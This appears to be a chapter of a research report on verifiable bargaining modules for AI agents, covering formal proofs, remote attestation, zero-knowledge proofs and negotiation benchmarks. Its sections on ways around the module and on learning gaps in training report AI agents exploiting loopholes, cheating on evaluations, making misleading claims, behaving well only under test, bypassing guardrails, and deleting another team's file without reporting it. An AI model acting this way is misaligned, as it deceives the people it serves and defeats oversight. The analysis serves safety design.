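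Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. Let *p* be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. DupocBot is coded to cooperate if it finds a proof of *p*, so one can prove that if *p* has a proof, *p* is true. By the theorem, any system that can prove this conditional can also prove *p*. If DupocBot searches through long enough proofs, it finds a proof of *p*, and both copies cooperate.

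The outcome depends on exactly how such a program is written. CupodBot reverses the default and cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, which sounds friendlier. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. They also prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs swaps those actions in the outcome, which implies that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other if they search far enough. A standard therefore has to specify code, because a description such as "cooperate with cooperators" fits programs that fail to cooperate with each other.

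All this depends on what each side can observe. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside randomised choices) are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both players defect. If company B could secretly swap its module after the check, the check would give A no more security than B's promise.

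Checking also has drawbacks. Macé and colleagues note that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them. In their experiments, greater transparency increased both how much cooperation could be stable and how much emerged when successful programs spread through a simulated population. A bargaining standard could limit both problems by letting each agent confirm only that the other runs an approved module. But developers could still use the same tools to certify programs outside the standard.

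### Proving what the code does

Nguyen and colleagues proved on paper that their freight engine never retracts an offer. A bargaining module could also guarantee that it never goes beyond its reservation value and that it always finishes. The illustrative procedure below has all three properties. It is for a module facing an opponent that has no such module, and it lets the learned model suggest how fast to concede.

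```
ask = opening demand, no lower than reserve
repeat for at most T rounds:
    s = the learned model's suggested demand
    ask = min(ask, max(reserve, s))
    if the other side's latest offer is at least ask:
        accept it and stop
    demand ask
    if the other side agrees:
        stop
walk away
```

Suppose company B has a reserve of 10 hours and opens at 60. If the learned model suggests 55, then 70, then 4, the module demands 55, 55 and 10.

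We can prove by induction that the module's demand never falls below the reserve. The opening demand is at least the reserve. Each later demand is the smaller of the previous demand and max(reserve, *s*), so if the previous demand is at least the reserve, the next one is too. The module accepts only offers that meet its demand, so it cannot agree to less than the reserve. The other two properties hold because the minimum of `ask` and another number is never above `ask`, so the demand never rises, and because the loop ends after *T* rounds.

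The proof holds whatever number the learned model suggests, so company B can rely on it without understanding that model. But the proof guarantees little about how good the deal is. When the model suggested 4, the module dropped its demand to 10 hours, which leaves B no better off than with no deal.

Working software can also fail in ways the proof above doesn't cover. The loop ends only if each round does, so the module needs time limits for the learned model's suggestion and the other side's reply. The proof assumes ordinary numbers, but many programming languages have a special value called "not a number". Depending on how the language defines min and max, a suggestion with that value could become the demand.

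A machine-checked proof can cover the compiled program, in which such details are explicit. Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

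Nobody has to trust the model that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small checking program rejects any invalid step, so a model that makes a mistake just has to try again. Proving properties of the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives this as a reason for proving a complete program correct in its compiled form on x86, a widely used type of processor.

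The Claude proofs are good evidence that proofs have become easier to produce, but they show only that programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A module could meet that standard and still give all 100 hours to company A. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

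Developers would therefore have to write down what a correct bargaining module does. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, choosing the specification and the assumptions becomes the hard part. For the cluster module, "splits the gains equally" is easy to specify. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, developers would also have to settle the direction of division, since they could prove that the code for either version meets its specification.

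### Showing which code is running

A *signed build* is the simplest tool for this. The maintainers of the standard publish the source code, compile it, and sign the program's *hash*, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compile the source code and get the same hash. A matching hash shows that a copy of the module is genuine, but company B could keep a genuine copy on its disk and run something else.

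*Remote attestation* addresses that problem with a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected processor area that Stephenson and colleagues proposed for selling inventions. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system structured much like an agent with a bargaining module. A guardrail, which is an open-source program containing safety checks, handles everything that goes into and out of a private AI agent. Outsiders don't need to see the agent to confirm that the guardrail ran. In the cluster dispute, their method would work as follows.

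1. The hardware loads B's module and records its hash.
2. The module takes in the fallbacks of 20 and 10 and returns an award of 55 and 45.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the module's hash and a second hash, which covers the figures and the award.
4. Company A checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's provider, that the module's hash matches the published one, and that the second hash matches the figures and the award it received.

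A should also send a fresh random number for B to include in its report, so that B cannot reuse an old one. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system, Omega, that does this.

The added time and expense are small for a high-stakes dispute. In Jin and colleagues' tests, running in protected hardware added 25 to 38 percent to response times. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, more than 18 times the price of a basic one, mainly because it needed more memory. The checks caught every change the researchers made to the guardrail, the report or the agent's reply. These tests show that the software works as designed, but not that the hardware would withstand an attack by its owner.

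The hardware is the main weakness. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the evidence depends on the design of the protected area, an up-to-date list of approved hashes, and trust in the vendor. Anyone who extracts a signing key from a chip can sign false reports about any code, and an AI developer with its own data centre has plenty of time to attempt this unobserved. A government may also not trust a vendor based in a rival country. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a way for Intel and AMD hardware to check each other, so that the two sides don't need a common vendor, but each still has to trust the other side's chip.

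Checking an agent's identity doesn't show that the module really decides, because an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026). Both companies would have to check each other's code before the talks. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol for mutual attestation between agents.

Company B could still cheat with genuine reports. It could run the module three times, with fallbacks of 10, 20 and 30, get awards of 45, 50 and 55 hours, and send only the last report. A standard should therefore require both sides to fix their figures before either module runs. B could still lie about its fallback, but it could not compare the awards from several false figures before choosing one.

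Nobody has yet tested all the pieces together. Jin and colleagues used real protected hardware, but their agent was a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram and did not negotiate. Bottazzi and Park tested agents in a negotiation, but only told them about the hardware. They point out that real hardware would have prevented the measurement, because it hides the agents' replies from outsiders, including researchers.

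Conventional code, rather than the language model, should check the certificates. As Bottazzi and Park note, a language model receives information about its surroundings only as text, so a claim of security and a real certificate reach it in the same form. A coded module can compare two hashes and stop if they differ.

### Proof without trusted hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a particular program produced a particular result, without revealing the program's private data. It relies on cryptography, so company A would not have to trust B's chips. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to one language model and then prove that each reply came from it.

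Proving a large model's replies takes a lot of computing power. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as running it normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds. Preparing the model took another 39 minutes, but this is needed only once.

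Proving that a bargaining module ran correctly should take much less computation than proving the same for a large language model. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion parameters for every token, or roughly 17 trillion parameter uses in a request of 1,024 tokens. The cluster formula needs only an addition, a subtraction and a division. No published test has measured the computation needed to prove a bargaining module, but so little arithmetic is unlikely to be the obstacle.

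The tools could still have flaws. FlashProve exists as a paper, as a protocol written in the proof-checking language Lean, and as running code, and Pogorelec reports that its developers do not promise that the three agree. Even a perfect proof that the module computed an award would not show that B's agent honoured it.

### What checks can establish about a learned negotiator

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs also work for end-to-end negotiators, since a network's parameters can be hashed like any other file. Company A could confirm that Company B is running the same network an auditor examined last month, but the auditor could tell A much less about what that network will do than about what a standardized module will do.

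The obvious method is to test the network. By the formula Gao used for false alarms, an auditor needs roughly 300,000 independent negotiations without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the network breaks a rule in fewer than one in 100,000 negotiations. This holds only if real negotiations resemble the tests, and a skilled opponent will look for situations that differ from them. Duclaux and colleagues add that a player who knows which inputs are tests can behave well on those and do anything elsewhere. They see the same problem in AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

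Reading the network's written reasoning is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead. Anthropic's team had the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. That would have come closest to revealing the rule a learned negotiator uses to bargain. But Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, including monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering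 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Monitoring of this kind can give useful warnings, but McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes texts show how much it can miss. To run such a monitor, Company A would also need access to B's network or an auditor whom both companies trust. DiGiovanni includes interpretability tools among the ways advanced AI systems might one day make their commitments verifiable. For now, these tools offer evidence about what a negotiator tends to do, whereas a proof about a module covers every input within its assumptions.

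| What company A wants to check | Explicit module | End-to-end negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| It has the stated properties | Proof, once someone has specified them | Evidence from tests and monitoring |
| It is what B is running | Attestation or zero-knowledge proof | The same tools, with much costlier proofs |
| Its inputs are true | Separate evidence | Separate evidence |
| The agent acts on its decision | Controls on the agent's actions | Controls on the agent's actions |

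### The agent around the module

A module makes checking harder in one respect, because the rest of the agent might get around it. Jin and colleagues warn that their private agent, which the hardware does not measure, might bypass the guardrail if it could run commands inside the protected area. They suggest letting developers load only text instructions that cannot run as code there. They also note that a malicious developer can study an open-source guardrail to find inputs that fool it. A bargaining module faces the same risk wherever it relies on the learned model to report what the other side offered.

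Cryptography can ensure that only the module can take certain actions. Suppose the protected area holds the only key that can sign agreements for company B, and only the module can use it. If the cluster's operator ignores any allocation that lacks the key's signature, B's learned model cannot make a different deal for the hours, however it was trained. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, goes further and measures the whole agent, including its code, its models, the user's input and the result. This would reveal that B had replaced its learned model, but a hash doesn't show how the model will behave.

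Another approach is to check what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system that certifies whether the observed actions of AI agents on supercomputers stay within limits derived from their authorised jobs. The operator of the shared cluster could use a similar system to confirm that B's jobs take no more than the 45 hours in the agreement. But the operator would see only what happens on the cluster. If B's learned model threatened company A by email to get five of those hours back, the operator's records would show nothing wrong, and every proof about the module's code would still be correct.

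## Ways around the module

A company can honour every award its module makes and still get more than its share. Its agent could send threatening emails, commit itself before the talks start, build up its fallback, treat the dispute as something other than bargaining, or act through a second agent that has no module. None of this requires false figures or altered code, so checks on them would not catch it.

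Game theory shows when these moves benefit an agent. Researchers have measured how often language models exploit gaps in rules, but their tests did not involve bargaining modules, so applying the results here is an inference.

### Committing before the talks

DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining divides an encounter at *T*, the first moment when both agents know which bargaining program the other has committed to. After *T*, the programs exchange demands and determine what each agent does if the demands clash. Before *T*, each agent can commit to limits on its own program, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. A module that takes over at the first offer cannot control what happened before *T*.

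An AI can also make an early commitment indirectly, through a successor. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. The successors would then demand 120 percent between them, and neither could back down.

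To see why an AI might take this risk, suppose the resource is worth 100 and a clash leaves both sides with nothing. An AI that doesn't lock in a demand relies on its module, which splits the resource equally with another module but accepts 40 if the other side has locked in a demand for 60.

| | AI 2 relies on its module | AI 2 locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 relies on its module** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
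| **AI 1 locks in 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If AI 1 thinks that AI 2 will lock in its demand with probability *q*, AI 1 does better by locking in when

$$60(1-q) > 50(1-q)+40q$$

which simplifies to *q* < 0.2. If each AI puts the probability at 10 percent, both lock in and both get nothing. DiGiovanni's model leaves room for this kind of mistake, because it does not assume that agents judge each other's commitments accurately or end up in an equilibrium.

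An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if it finds that the other AI has made an incompatible one. But the Center points out that the other AI could exploit this promise by demanding more, so each may prefer to stay committed to its demand. An AI can also close its channels so that the other gains nothing by making a commitment to influence it. DiGiovanni calls this risky because the other AI might do the same.

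One remedy is to activate the module earlier, so that the agent cannot make any binding commitment without it. This restriction would have to cover successors and changes to the agent's own values, and it might block useful commitments. According to the Center, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. Earlier activation cannot undo what an agent or its developer did before installing the module.

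The module could also make early demands unprofitable by sometimes refusing them. If it accepts a locked-in demand for 60 with probability *p*, the other side can expect 60*p* on average. When *p* is below 5/6, this is less than the 50 it would have received by bargaining through the module, so the module has to refuse slightly more than one such demand in six. A published standard helps because the policy deters only agents that know about it before they commit. Once an agent has committed, refusing its demand causes a real conflict and deters nothing in that dispute.

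### Building up a fallback

A party can raise its award by improving its fallback as well as by exaggerating it. Suppose two parties whose fallbacks are worth nothing divide 100 by the Nash rule, so each gets 50. If party 1 improves its fallback to 20, it gets 60, which is its fallback plus half of the remaining 80. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the fallback is real.

Party 1 gains just as much by making failure worse for the other side. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes this problem in a rule called the CoCo value, which bases the disagreement point on how each side would act if it were trying to beat the other. If one party acquires an option that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, the rule awards the first party an extra 500 dollars without its having to use the option. Nash analysed players who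 choose their fallback actions to improve their bargaining position in 1953. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that bargaining from such threats can lead to outcomes worse than a Nash equilibrium.

When both sides build up their fallbacks, the gains can cancel out. Suppose a party can spend 10 to raise its fallback by 30. If only one party does this, it gets 15 more from the bargain. If both do it, each still gets 50 but has spent 10.

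In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) asked which bargaining rules lead parties to waste the most on arms. In their model, each party divides its resources between guns and production, and a fixed rule then divides a disputed piece of land. They compared the egalitarian rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and an "equal sacrifice" rule, under which both parties fall equally far short of their best possible payoffs. They proved that identical parties arm most under the egalitarian rule and least under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the land under all three rules, so the extra guns benefit neither. Under the egalitarian rule, a party that arms keeps the whole benefit of its stronger fallback, while both parties share the loss from the smaller surplus.

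In simulations by Anbarci and colleagues, the Nash rule behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky, though they did not prove where it ranks. A follow-up paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that the Nash rule always leads to some arming. If the gains from trade are large, at least one of the other rules can support peace with no arms.

This is a reason to standardize a rule that gives fallbacks less weight, but such a rule would not help in the cluster dispute. The ranking depends on diminishing returns, where each extra piece of land is worth less than the last. Cluster hours don't have diminishing returns, so all four rules reward a stronger fallback equally. The ranking can also fail to hold when the parties are very different.

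A more direct remedy is to use fallback figures from a fixed date in the past. If the standard recorded both fallbacks as 0 in January, a party that raises its own to 20 in June still gets 50. But a party that raises its fallback to 70 will walk away from 50 or demand more than 70 to stay. A fixed date therefore deters small increases better than large ones, and parties that know the date in advance can raise their fallbacks before it.

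*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) identifies another drawback of basing awards on fixed history. In its model, each of two players can stay flexible or give up a small amount of payoff to commit to a share. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus by a default split, which corresponds roughly to a module's award. If their commitments clash, they get nothing.

When the players cannot influence the default, they never commit to less than the whole surplus. Because committing is costly, a player commits only to a share larger than the default gives them. Any two such commitments are incompatible, so the size of a commitment matters only when the other player is flexible, and then the best demand is the whole surplus. If the cost of committing is small enough, the players cannot both stay flexible in equilibrium, because either would gain by committing to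 the whole surplus.

The result changes if each agreement becomes the default for the next round. Giving way then sets a bad precedent, and Pei proves that patient players with low commitment costs can sustain an equilibrium in which both commit to half in almost every round. A standard that fixes the default would remove this effect. That loss would matter less if the module could also stop agents from committing, which Pei's players are always free to do.

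Diffractor suggests limiting the fallback to what each side would choose if talks failed, given what the other would do. This rules out threats that a party makes only because it expects the other to give in. But many disputes have several such fallbacks, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. One commenter adds that, under this rule, agents would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining so that they would choose more damaging fallbacks.

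Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that a constant disagreement point makes sense only if something protects it from the negotiation, as a home protects people who walk away from an argument. The protection could be a physical barrier, an existing convention, or a rule the parties would have accepted before they knew their positions. In the cluster dispute, a rule against interfering with each other's machines would stop A from lowering B's fallback but not from buying more machines, which the standard could hardly forbid.

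### Keeping a dispute away from the module

A trigger can miss a dispute by accident, but an agent may also have a reason to avoid setting it off. Company B's learned model has a target of at least 50 cluster hours and predicts that it will get 45 from the module. It could make up the difference by running five hours of extra jobs and recording them as maintenance, without making an offer or a threat.

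Language models can exploit loose wording like this even when they understand what it means. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while also complying with the user. The user then asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, but when the researchers asked what the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. In another experiment, models had to apply tax laws and game rules that had two possible readings. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B, tended to choose the reading that benefited them.

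Other models in the study mostly gave away more than one object, and all of the models are old by late 2026. The researchers had also given each model a goal that conflicted with the user's. But an agent that represents one company in a dispute has a conflicting goal too, and a standard that sends "disputes over shared resources" to the module would give that agent plenty of room to interpret it.

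An agent may also settle a conflict over resources without treating it as a conflict. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team still needed and finished without reporting this. The two teams had competing claims on the space but never exchanged a message that a trigger could have examined.

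Delegation creates a similar gap. If B's main agent has the module but its scheduling agent does not, the scheduling agent can press for extra hours while the main agent keeps every agreement. A standard could require every agent that acts for B to have the module, or at least to obey its awards. The auditable subagents that the Center on Long-Term Risk envisions would make this rule enforceable.

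The rule works only for agents that A knows about. B could also benefit from the actions of an employee, a contractor or a friendly third company that never accepted the standard. The cluster's operator can partly prevent this by refusing any job that the signed agreement doesn't cover, whoever submits it, but few real disputes have one operator who controls everything at stake.

### Talking around the formal offers

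In a system with a bargaining module, the learned models may still talk while the modules exchange offers. Language models sometimes say misleading things in negotiations. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller played by Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted $1.29 but described $1.95 as a fair price. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller played by Claude Sonnet 5 received three offers above its cost of 22.4 but publicly claimed that it would not gain from them. The researchers caution that this example does not show that the seller intended to deceive or that its claim influenced the buyer. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most noticeably o4-mini, falsely claimed to have alternatives.

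There is less evidence that such talk works. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, agents that knew the other side's true limit made softer opening offers and conceded more than agents that did not, so their knowledge did not get them better prices. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) finds that rephrasing a request gains little and that which model receives it matters more. It also finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse, so a resistant model may not stay resistant after fine-tuning.

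A module should weaken some of these influences further. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that the agreements language models reach depend heavily on the opening offers and much less on what the two sides value. A module that calculates the award from the payoffs does not use opening offers. Talk can still affect the result by changing the figures that a learned model gives the module, or by persuading a manager to stop the module. It can also extract concessions outside the formal agreement, as when B demands five of A's hours back by email.

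Developers could restrict the learned model to putting already-made decisions into words, as *TERMS-Bench* does for its simulated counterpart. The program there can also set how aggressive, polite and wordy the message is, so a standard would have to fix the tone as well. Restrictions also make it harder to find out what the other side needs, which people do through conversation. In *LLM Rationalis?*, 30 percent of the strategies people used involved listening and asking questions for this purpose, compared with less than 5 percent for the models. Bare offers might never reveal that A needs its hours on weekdays and B can use weekends. An agent could also still send an email, because the restrictions cover only the module's own channel.

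### Learning the gaps in training

An agent can get around its module without planning to, and its learned model need not represent the module as an obstacle. Suppose a developer keeps the module fixed and trains B's agent on the number of cluster hours it ends up with. In some training runs, the learned model happens to rent spare machines before the talks, which raises B's fallback by 10 hours and its award by 5. Training then makes early renting more likely, as it would any other habit that raised the score.

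Researchers already train negotiators on outcomes. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach and criticizes systems with separate offer generators for taking strategic decisions away from the language model. In an agent with a bargaining module, such training could affect only the decisions the learned model still controls, including what it does before the talks and how it describes a situation to the trigger.

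Tests of cheating on ordinary tasks support part of this argument. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Agents can therefore try to pass an explicit check instead of doing the task it was meant to measure, and one agent's workaround can spread to others.

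How often this happens varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

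Faisal reports the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two developers could install identical modules in agents that behave very differently around them, so one developer's good record would not justify trusting another's agent.

Capability alone doesn't seem to explain the differences. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, including 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. According to the news site CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and its researchers suspect the training methods. If they are right, developers may be able to train agents that mostly avoid exploiting the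 gaps, and Gray Swan's lowest scores suggest that some are getting close.

These tests show that models exploit gaps in explicit checks, but not that a model trained around a bargaining module would learn to build up its fallback options or avoid triggering the module. A developer could test this by training two agents on the same disputes, one with a module and one without, and comparing what they do before the talks begin.

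A standard could penalise any action that affects a disputed resource and that the agent can't explain as ordinary work. Results from cheating tests suggest that penalties would help but not be enough. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent when the models were given a list of forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more under some of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted towards a different kind of shortcut. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

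In bargaining, unlike in these tests, many suspicious actions can also be legitimate. A company may buy spare machines to get a better award or because it needs them, and its agent can claim it needs them in either case. Heavy penalties would discourage useful investment, and companies would treat light ones as a business expense.

### If both modules were perfectly verified

Suppose each company could be certain of the other's module, including its code, its inputs and its control over the formal agreement. Neither could then swap the module, lie about its fallback or sign a different deal. But in DiGiovanni's terms, the agents have this certainty only once they reach *T*, so it doesn't restrict what they did before then.

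Agents could still make early commitments wherever the module did not control them. The tools that let A confirm B's module would also let B prove that its successor will never accept less than 60 percent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. Full transparency also leaves open how agents will use it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites work in which outcomes were unstable even though agents could read each other's code, and experiments in which language models playing such games both cooperated and deceived.

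Reclassification and delegation would also still work against a perfect module, because it acts only on the disputes that reach it. Verifying the trigger would help with disputes it could detect, but not with those handled through an unknown agent. Side conversation would matter less because it could no longer change the figures, but it could still influence managers and anything outside the agreement.

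Building up a real fallback would be the hardest of these to prevent. It breaks no rule, and verification makes it a safer investment. If A has verified that B's module splits the gains equally, it can calculate how much buying a machine will add to its award before buying it.

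## How explicit rules and learned negotiators compare

An agent with a bargaining module lets a fixed procedure make decisions that its learned model might make better. The most direct measure of any resulting loss in performance comes from TERMS-Bench, where a program sets the simulated counterpart's price before a language model writes the message. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models and three simple rules in the same 1,800 simulated price negotiations.

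### Thirteen models and three simple rules

With every new offer, an agent gives up a fixed share of the remaining distance to its limit. The share is 1, 10 or 30 percent, depending on the rule. A seller that opens at 200 dollars, has a limit of 100 and follows the 30 percent rule next asks for 170, then 149, then about 134. The agent concedes at the same rate whatever the other side writes.

The counterpart had a hidden price limit, a level of urgency and a temperament. In 1,200 negotiations some price suited both sides, and in the other 600 none did. "Surplus" in the table is the share of the available gain that an agent captured, counting a failed negotiation as zero. Belief error is the average of a model's errors about the counterpart's limit, urgency and temperament. Violations include illegal prices, invalid moves and offers beyond the agent's own limit.

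| Agent | Surplus | Lead over the best rule, in points | Possible deals closed | Belief error | Negotiations with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 30.7 | 99.3% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 29.9 | 95.1% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 27.3 | 98.2% | 0.229 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 25.3 | 99.8% | 0.260 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 25.2 | 99.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
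| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 23.1 | 97.5% | 0.228 | 0.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 21.9 | 99.2% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 21.7 | 98.2% | 0.237 | 2.06% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 21.4 | 99.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.7% | 21.0 | 97.1% | 0.236 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 14.4 | 99.4% | 0.242 | 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 13.5 | 99.9% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | −19.8 | 52.2% | 0.251 | 0% |
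| 30 percent rule | 38.7% | – | 99.9% | – | 0% |
| 10 percent rule | 29.0% | – | 94.5% | – | 0% |
| 1 percent rule | 27.3% | – | 92.2% | – | 0% |

Twelve of the 13 models beat the best rule. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model included for reference. It lost to all three rules, largely because it failed to close almost half of the possible deals. In another test with business costs, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best rule earned $48,776 on the same 192 scenarios.

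The rules never exceeded their limits, and most of the models rarely did. Qwen3.6-Plus made the only false agreement, reaching a deal in one of its 600 negotiations where no price suited both sides. GLM-5.1 had the second-highest surplus but sometimes made offers beyond its own limit when no deal was possible.

More accurate beliefs about the counterpart did not reliably lead to better deals. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but only the ninth-highest surplus. Every model also captured less surplus when the counterpart's messages contained honest clues to its temperament than when they didn't. The loss reached 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to warm messages causing excessive concessions and pressuring messages causing erratic play, neither of which can affect a rule that ignores messages.

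The researchers also computed the policy that would do best on average against their simulated counterparts. Measured against this policy, the best models scored about 77 percent and the 30 percent rule scored 43 percent. The ideal policy is also an explicit procedure, so the three rules lost because they were crude. But computing it required complete knowledge of how the counterpart makes decisions, which nobody has about a real opponent.

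### Training models to bargain

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, can raise the learned side's score a good deal further. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy Amazon products. The model's reward was the share of the available gain it kept. A failed negotiation scored 0, and an offer above the budget ended the talks with a score of −1. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training.

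Training drastically changed the model's bargaining style. Given a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its entire budget. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought the product at that price.

On 128 new products, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.77. The same model scored 0.01 before training, and GPT-5.4, the best of the untrained models, scored 0.40. The trained buyer also did best against sellers that begged, insulted the buyer or refused nearly every offer. Against an unfamiliar seller played by GPT-5.4, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as buyer. Those last figures need some caution because the paper gives the same 0.41 as the average over all negotiations and over completed deals alone, which can't both be right when a quarter of the possible deals fell through.

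*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* applies the method to a seller that can send only seven messages in total to three buyers with hidden budgets. The buyers had already been trained to bargain. The trained seller averaged 0.58, compared with 0.12 for GPT-5.1. Most of its skill was in finding the richest buyer, who accounted for 99.5 percent of its deals and 38.2 percent of GPT-5.1's. The lead narrowed to 0.54 against 0.40 in a market with five buyers who were more varied and chose their own opening bids, because those bids often revealed who had the most money.

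Training doesn't always work this well. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, which OpenAI's o3 won as both buyer and seller. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, then conceded readily, and it captured 77 percent of the gain on its deals. The researchers then trained two smaller models in two stages. Imitating recorded negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, but in most cases they closed fewer deals. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, the share of possible deals it closed fell from 97.3 percent to 49.3 percent.

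Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the number of deals but undid the improvement in their terms. The larger model finished with 40.2 percent of the gain, close to the 39.4 percent it started with. The reward was at fault because it gave an agent the same outcome score for walking away from a bad deal as for accepting one at a loss, so the agent learned to close deals. The two more successful projects penalised any breach of the price limit.

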